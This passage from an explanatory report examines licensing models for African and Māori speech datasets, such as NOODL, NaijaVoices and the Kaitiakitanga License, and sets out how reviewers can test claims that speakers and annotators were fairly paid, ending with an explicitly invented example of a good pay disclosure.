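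Under the commercial agreement, all proceeds go to one party, which may spend them only on producing more isiXhosa data or, if the parties agree, data in other African languages. The eight original speakers received an unstated rate that the paper calls fair. They earn from later sales only if the project hires them again. The parties can presumably hold each other to the agreement, but its published clauses give the speakers no right to enforce it.

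Rajab and colleagues project that licence fees could expand the dataset from 10 hours of speech to 893 in a year, but their stated assumptions support far less growth. They assume that monthly revenue starts at 1 percent of the original cost and grows by 20 percent each quarter. Over a year, that comes to about 16 percent of the original cost, enough for 1.6 more hours at the same cost per hour. Licensing may still work with a few large buyers, but the projection isn't evidence that it will.

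NaijaVoices, a Nigerian community project, is a much larger test. It collected 1,838 hours of Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba speech from 5,455 speakers, according to *The NaijaVoices Dataset* (Emezue, Awobade and colleagues, 2025). The project calls its approach "data farming", in contrast to data mining, because the communities that produce the data are supposed to benefit from it.

The paper calls the speakers "voice donors" and doesn't say what, if anything, they were paid. Most recorded 240 sentences, which would take 80 minutes at twenty seconds a sentence. But about 105 recorded at least 6,000 each, which would take more than 33 hours at the same pace. If the speakers received no wage, a promise of later benefits for the community is a poor substitute.

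Researchers can use the NaijaVoices recordings for free under a non-commercial Creative Commons licence, while companies have to join a membership tier and obtain a waiver (NaijaVoices). NaijaVoices grants the waivers, so it would also have to pursue any company that used the data without one. *Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data* reports that commercial agreements return support to the language communities, but gives no amounts.

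At least one large company, Meta, has supported the work. Its paper *Omnilingual ASR* reports that it backed an initiative by NaijaVoices and its partner Lanfrica that produced datasets in 11 more African languages. Meta supported new recordings, so this doesn't show that companies will pay licence fees for existing ones.

A fund also needs someone to decide what benefits the community, and speakers may disagree with that person's choices. About a quarter of the NaijaVoices speakers were between 6 and 17 years old. They had little chance to influence the terms when they were recorded, and many will be adults while the dataset is still in use. A project that records children should let them review its decisions once they grow up and, if possible, withdraw.

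### Charging by country

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) is named after an Igbo phrase for raising up a community. Okorie and Omino (2025) explain in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* that they designed it because standard open licences treat all users alike, whatever their resources. Okorie has also pointed out that communities end up paying for products built on their own data.

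NOODL therefore sets terms by the user's country. Users in developing countries, meaning any that the World Bank doesn't class as high-income, may use the data for free if they credit its source and share adapted versions on similar terms. Users elsewhere must pay a royalty or provide another benefit, such as training or access to computers, before they start, according to *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, a summary by CIPIT, a law research centre at Kenya's Strathmore University. The dataset's provider decides what to ask for.

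The payment goes to the provider, which may be a university rather than the speakers. CIPIT recommends a "split sheet" on which everyone involved agrees at the start what percentage each person contributed. A project could use the sheet to share royalties with speakers, but only if it lists them as well as the researchers.

The first speech dataset under NOODL, 51 hours of Dholuo from 59 speakers, shows how much the licence's effect depends on the provider. Community representatives attended workshops on licensing and helped choose the terms. But Mozilla Data Collective's *DhoNam* (2025), the page that offers the dataset, says only that users in developed countries are "encouraged" to form partnerships that benefit Dholuo speakers, and it names no price. A company could read this as optional, even though the licence requires a benefit.

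In *NOODL*, a study commissioned by the Mozilla Foundation, Tarkowski (2026) sees the licence as a promising experiment but doubts that communities can enforce it. He also notes that Chinese companies owe nothing, because China doesn't count as a developed country under the licence. Even if the World Bank reclassified China, Chinese companies would have a five-year grace period. Tarkowski describes the Dholuo collection as the only dataset under the licence, but *Mafoko* (2025), a collection of specialist terms in South African languages, already used it.

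### Guardianship

Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that objected to Whisper, puts control before payment. Its Kaitiakitanga License, named after the Māori word for guardianship, has versions for several of its tools. Under one version, Te Hiku becomes the guardian of all data that users share with it (Te Hiku Media). As guardian, Te Hiku looks after the data on behalf of others, so the licence doesn't treat the data as Te Hiku's property to sell.

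Te Hiku Media argues in its licence against making everything public, because many Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from public data and, by opening everything, would further allow themselves to be "colonised digitally in the modern world" (Te Hiku Media). In practice, a user has to agree terms with Te Hiku, and there is no standard price to show what a company would owe. Tarkowski describes the aim as returning benefits to the communities that supplied the data.

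Te Hiku also has to enforce the terms itself, with limited resources. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2023) says its small team can't respond to every request and puts Indigenous communities first. A New Zealand government lab uses the licence by default for Māori cultural content, with Te Hiku's permission, according to Digital.govt.nz's *sharing cultural content made with the lab*.

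Guardianship works best when speakers already trust the guardian, as Te Hiku's contributors presumably did. A new company calling itself a guardian would deserve more suspicion. Speakers could reasonably ask who appointed it, whether they can replace it and which buyers it has turned down.

### Selling through Mozilla Data Collective

Few communities can build their own download site, check each user and collect payments. Mozilla Data Collective, the data-sharing platform that also distributes Common Voice, offers to do part of this for them. Its staff explained in a talk for the Open Source Initiative that data owners can set the licence, decide who gets access and choose whether to charge.

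Mozilla Data Collective hosts the Dholuo collection and some of the recordings that NaijaVoices licenses. One of the NaijaVoices datasets, *Speech Data Collection for The Nupe Language*, has less than three hours of speech from eight people. Anyone who wants to use it commercially has to write to NaijaVoices for a waiver and negotiate the price with that community rather than with the platform.

Mozilla Data Collective doesn't appear to have published sales figures, so outsiders can't tell how many owners charge, how many buyers pay or whether any of the money reaches speakers. Someone choosing a platform should ask for those numbers and not assume that the option to charge will produce an income.

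A platform with user accounts makes licences easier to enforce, because the copyright owner may be able to rely on the terms each user accepted, even where copyright law would allow the training. Melissa Omino, one of NOODL's designers, explains in *Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data* that copyright normally belongs to whoever made the recording. Speakers therefore usually can't sue over a breach themselves.

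When a company keeps its training data secret, a download record at least shows that it obtained a copy. Small communities also need someone to pay for a lawyer, and a fund could do this by setting aside part of its licence income.

### When a fee shuts people out

Charging for data conflicts with the aim of making it open to everyone, including the African researchers who rely heavily on using and resharing data about African languages (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Masakhane, an African research collective, released several of its datasets under standard open licences that allow commercial use.

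Terms based on location place obligations on some of the wrong people. A Kenyan student who moves to Manchester would probably have to offer a benefit before using a NOODL dataset, as would a two-person company in Lisbon, but a large Chinese company currently would not. Lelapa AI, the South African research lab behind Esethu, preferred to separate Africa from everywhere else. The Chinese company would then have to pay, but so would a start-up in Nepal. An American company could arguably avoid the fee by setting up a subsidiary headquartered in Nairobi.

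Licence restrictions can hinder even the people they favour. According to CIPIT's summary of NOODL, users in developing countries must check a recipient's location before sending adapted data to a richer country. A Ugandan student who improves a dataset therefore couldn't simply post it on a public website. Licences that require adapted versions to keep the same terms can also conflict with each other. A developer merging NaijaVoices recordings with the Dholuo collection may find that each licence requires the combined dataset to be released under that licence's terms.

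"Non-commercial" is also unclear. Okorie and Omino acknowledge that uncertainty about its meaning has caused trouble for users of Creative Commons data. A university lab with a corporate sponsor might reasonably wonder whether it needs a waiver, and a cautious lab will choose another dataset. The NaijaVoices page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, recorded 1,446 downloads in one month. Registration therefore doesn't deter everyone, but the count leaves out people who gave up.

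Tarkowski defends some of this inconvenience because having to contact a community before using its data makes users recognise that the community exists and has interests. This is a good reason to make a large company write an email, but a weaker one for requiring it of every student, especially if nobody has time to reply.

Without a suitable restrictive licence, a dataset may not be released at all. Rajab and colleagues describe a project that collected more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a Namibian dialect, with English translations. The team didn't release them because it couldn't find a suitable licence that would benefit the people who had made them. A licence that charged companies would have given researchers more access to that dataset than they had. By contrast, according to Okorie, many funders of African datasets require recipients to waive their rights under CC0, which leaves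 communities no choice.

A fee based on a company's size would avoid some of these problems. A licence could be free for research and for any company with less than, say, $1 million in annual revenue, wherever it is based. Larger companies, such as Google and Alibaba, would pay a published price. The owner would still have to check revenue and find large companies that hadn't paid, but would have far fewer users to deal with.

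Open release remains a reasonable choice when a grant has paid the speakers properly and the main aim is to get their language into as many products as possible. The project should tell speakers before they record that they will receive no later income, because a dataset that is given away produces no sales revenue to share.

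## Checking a claim that contributors were fairly paid

Dataset papers and grant reports often deal with pay in one sentence, such as "participants were fairly compensated". That may be true, but it doesn't tell a reviewer whether a speaker earned $1 an hour or $20. A reviewer, buyer or funder can find out by asking these questions in order:

1. Whom did the project pay? It may have paid speakers but not validators, or given nothing to people who failed a screening test.
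2. What unit did it pay for? An hour of work, an hour of recorded audio and an hour of published audio are very different amounts.
3. How long did the work take, including instructions, waiting and corrections? The slower workers' times matter as well as the median.
4. How much work did the project reject, and did it pay for that work?
5. Which benchmark did it use? "Above minimum wage" means little without a place, a date and an amount.
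6. What rights did people give up, and for how long?
7. Can the project prove that people received the money?

A reader can calculate effective hourly pay from the first four answers and the workers' costs, using the formula for speakers' rates, and then compare it with the benchmark to see whether it is low for the area. The question about rights matters even when the wage is good, because the same payment may also have bought a permanent licence.

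### Three published statements

*NaijaS2ST*, the Nigerian speech translation project, reports paying speakers $15 for about 250 sentences and calls this a fair rate in Nigeria. *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026), which describes a collection of phone conversations from 36,691 speakers for testing speech recognition, says that "approved participants were compensated for their contributions". Banga and colleagues write only that Monsoon's contributors "are paid".

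| Question | *NaijaS2ST* | *Voice of India* | *Monsoon* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who received money | Speakers, coordinators, translators | "Approved" speakers | Contributors |
| Unit and rate | $15 per 250 sentences | Not stated | Not stated |
| Working time | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Rejected work | Hours before and after checks, for training data | Filters described, pay for rejected audio not stated | About a third of audio lost, pay for it not stated |
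| Benchmark | "Fair" in Nigeria | None | None |
| Rights | Public licence | Informed consent, terms not stated | Model training and distribution |
| Proof of payment | None | None | None |

### What $15 for 250 sentences comes to

The 216 Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá speakers in Nigeria recorded about 214 hours in total, or roughly an hour each. That is about 14 seconds a sentence, compared with six seconds in the Kenyan project AfriVoices-KE. The Nigerian rate was more than three times the Kenyan rate per sentence, but because the sentences were longer, it was only about 1.3 to 1.7 times the Kenyan rate per minute of recording.

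The earlier estimate of $10.80 an hour was based on twenty seconds a sentence, a fast pace here. It leaves a speaker six seconds to find the next sentence and send the recording through Telegram, the messaging app the project used. If she also listens to each recording and sometimes repeats one, she might need forty seconds a sentence. The batch then takes two hours and 47 minutes, and her pay falls to $5.40 an hour. Another 45 minutes for instructions and corrections, plus $1 for mobile data, would reduce it to about $4 an hour.

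Even $4 an hour is far above Nigeria's national minimum wage, which was set in 2024 at ₦70,000 a month, or well under $1 an hour. The claim of fair pay is therefore believable as a claim about wages, although the researchers don't name a benchmark or report how long anyone worked.

The researchers are less clear about who bore the cost of rejected recordings. Quality checks removed about 3 percent of the Yorùbá training audio but 24 percent of the Nigerian Pidgin. The project paid per 250 sentences "recorded", which suggests that speakers kept their money when checks removed their audio. But the researchers also asked some people to re-record segments, and they don't mention paying extra for that.

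The answer on rights is the weakest. Speakers knew their recordings would be public but understood them to be for research only. The project released its resources under CC BY, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone use them commercially if they credit the source. A reviewer should ask to see the consent form, because a fair wage for two or three hours of reading doesn't make up for a licence broader than the one speakers agreed to.

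### When the rate is missing

At a given hourly rate, a speaker's pay depends on which audio the project pays for. Voice of India published 536 hours, an average of 53 seconds per speaker. Before filtering for sound quality and selecting the final set, Bhogale and colleagues had about 1,000 hours in each of 15 languages that had passed automated language checks. If the same speakers supplied all of that audio, they averaged about 24 minutes each. At a hypothetical rate of ₹300 an hour, the average speaker would earn about ₹4 for published audio alone, or about ₹120 for everything that passed the language checks.

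The word "approved" also needs explaining. Contributors had to pass a language test before they could record, and it is unclear from the statement whether those who failed were paid for taking it.

The range for Monsoon is similarly wide. Its seven main corpora average 35 minutes per speaker. Since the project records about fifteen hours for each hour it publishes, a speaker may have recorded close to nine hours, or less if many of the people recorded don't appear in the published set. Monsoon also records conversations, in which each person spends much of the time listening, so a speaker paid only for her own speech might earn half the advertised hourly rate.

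Neither project reports what its annotators earned, although both relied on several rounds of human checking. Banga and colleagues accept an annotator's segments only if at least 98 percent of a sample is correct. A buyer should ask whether an annotator whose sample is 97 percent correct still gets paid.

The missing figures aren't evidence of low pay, since both projects may have paid well and research papers have strict page limits. But a pay rate and its unit fit in half a line. Ten of Monsoon's eleven authors also worked on Voice of India, so a reviewer could probably get the figures for both projects from the same people.

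### What datasheets and conferences require

A datasheet is a standard set of questions that a dataset's creators answer when they publish it. In *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023), Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues reviewed 220 speech datasets and then added questions about speech to an earlier general template. The combined template's only question about pay, which comes from the general version, is who took part in collecting the data and how they were compensated, for example how much crowd workers were paid.

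None of the added speech questions is about pay. One covers how many hours the project collected, including any it left out and why, which helps with the question about rejected work. The researchers did look for payment when they examined a sample of 100 datasets. But a project can answer the template's pay question with "fairly" and give no figures.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional body in language technology, now asks conference authors to state on a checklist how they recruited and paid people and whether the pay was adequate for where those people live. Since the EMNLP conference in 2025, organisers have published the completed checklist with each accepted paper, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Misleading answers can lead to rejection without full review. However,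 authors may answer "no" if they justify it, and they often answer "yes" by citing a section of the paper, so a reviewer has to look there for the numbers.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asks for disclosure and also requires researchers to pay crowd workers and contractors at least the minimum hourly rate in the region where the work takes place. A project that pays by the sentence can't show that it complied unless it knows how long the sentences took. NeurIPS (2026) also introduced compulsory "Responsible AI" fields for dataset submissions this year. But it tells reviewers of those submissions that a "no" to some checklist questions is typically not grounds for rejection, so a reviewer who cares about pay will have to raise it directly.

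Funders often rely on ethics review, which doesn't set a minimum wage. A funder that wants pay figures should require them in the grant agreement. It could hold back the institution's final instalment until it receives them, but never money meant for the speakers.

Under the EU's 2014 public procurement directive, public buyers must ask a bidder to explain an abnormally low price, and must reject the bid if the price is low because the bidder breaks applicable labour law. In the United States, the Service Contract Act requires contractors to pay locally prevailing wages to service employees on most federal service contracts above $2,500. Neither rule does much to protect a self-employed speaker in Lagos, so a buyer who wants her to earn a certain amount has to put that amount in the contract.

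### Sony's FHIBE

Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) is a set of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people, made to test image software for bias. It contains no speech recordings, but its creators documented their pay terms more fully than any of the three speech projects did.

Sony assessed ten data vendors, gave six a small trial and chose four, according to *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025). It searched for complaints and legal action against the vendors by people who had worked for them. Before collection began, it checked that each vendor would tell people the rate in advance and pay them at least the hourly minimum wage in the country where they lived. Contributors can later withdraw from the dataset and keep their pay, and Sony then tells users to delete the old version. A buyer of speech recordings could take all of these steps.

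There is less evidence that people received the money. Hutiri and Hoag state that everyone earned at least the minimum wage. Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* (2025), a company article, reports that vendors "were asked" to pay it and that many people earned much more. A request to a vendor is weaker evidence than a payment record, and neither document gives the rates paid or hours worked.

An hourly minimum is also an odd benchmark for this project because people could submit photographs they had taken years earlier. If someone spent ten minutes finding an old picture and filling in the form, the US federal minimum wage for that time would be $1.21. Sony mostly needed her permission to publish her face, and the minimum wage doesn't account for the value of that permission.

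The datasheet is unusual in giving costs. Collecting the images cost about $308,500, or $156 for each person pictured, and quality checks, legal services and the data platform cost roughly another $450,000. The $156 also covered vendors' expenses, so it isn't what people earned. The datasheet doesn't include enough information to estimate anyone's hourly pay, but a footnote in *NaijaS2ST* provides a starting point for estimating what its own contributors earned per hour.

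### Signs of a weak claim

The most common warning sign is a rate per hour of audio that doesn't say how long the work took. AfriVoices-KE probably reported its transcribers' pay this way. Other claims use a real figure that doesn't show whether contributors were fairly paid. "Up to $25 an hour" is what the best-paid person earned, perhaps for one task. "We spent $50,000 on data collection" includes the vendor's share. Slow workers may have earned half the reported average, and a national minimum wage may be far below the legal rate in the city where people worked. When a paper uses vague words such as "honorarium", "token" or "incentive", a reviewer should ask how much people received and whether it was cash.

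A reviewer can also check whether the figures are consistent. *NaijaS2ST* reports paying translators $0.50 a sentence and more than $11,000 in total, which would cover over 22,000 sentences, but its list of sources shows only about 8,500 newly added sentences. There may be a simple explanation, such as paying a second translator to check the work, but a reviewer should ask for it.

### A model disclosure

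A project can answer all seven questions in one paragraph. The project and results in this example are invented, but the wage benchmarks are the Kenyan ones used earlier.

> Between May and July 2026, the project paid 400 adults in rural Kericho, Kenya, to read 300 Kalenjin sentences each. Everyone received KSh 700 by mobile money within seven days, plus KSh 100 for travel and data. The median session took 2 hours, including instructions, so median pay after costs was KSh 350 an hour. The slowest tenth took at least 3.5 hours and earned KSh 200 an hour or less. The project topped up 11 people to KSh 177 an hour, the local living wage in 2025; the legal minimum was KSh 90.17. Payments to speakers came to about KSh 321,000. Speakers recorded 200 hours and received full pay even for the 80 hours that were left out of the dataset. Eight validators earned KSh 250 an hour for 640 hours, including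 training and waiting. Speakers licensed their recordings for research and commercial speech recognition, but not voice cloning. They will receive no royalties, and can withdraw from future releases without repaying anything. An auditor phoned 60 randomly chosen speakers. Fifty-eight confirmed full payment, and the project has since paid the other two.

A reader can check the figures in this paragraph against each other. For example, 400 payments of KSh 800 make KSh 320,000, which leaves about KSh 1,000 for the top-ups. *Scaling up SoccerNet with multi-view spatial localization and re-identification*, which describes a collection of labelled football video, comes close to this standard. It reports that 83 Belgian students worked for about 6,000 hours in total and took home roughly €10.58 an hour, at a cost to the project of €11.54 an hour. Those figures imply about 72 hours of work per student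 and a total cost of around €69,000.

Vendors may object that their rates are a trade secret. A buyer can agree to keep the price list confidential but still insist on inspecting payment records and publishing the lowest effective hourly pay. If an older project never logged working time, a reviewer can ask the project's organizers to time ten people of different ages on a sample of the original task. The result is only an estimate, but it will show whether the claim of fair pay is plausible.
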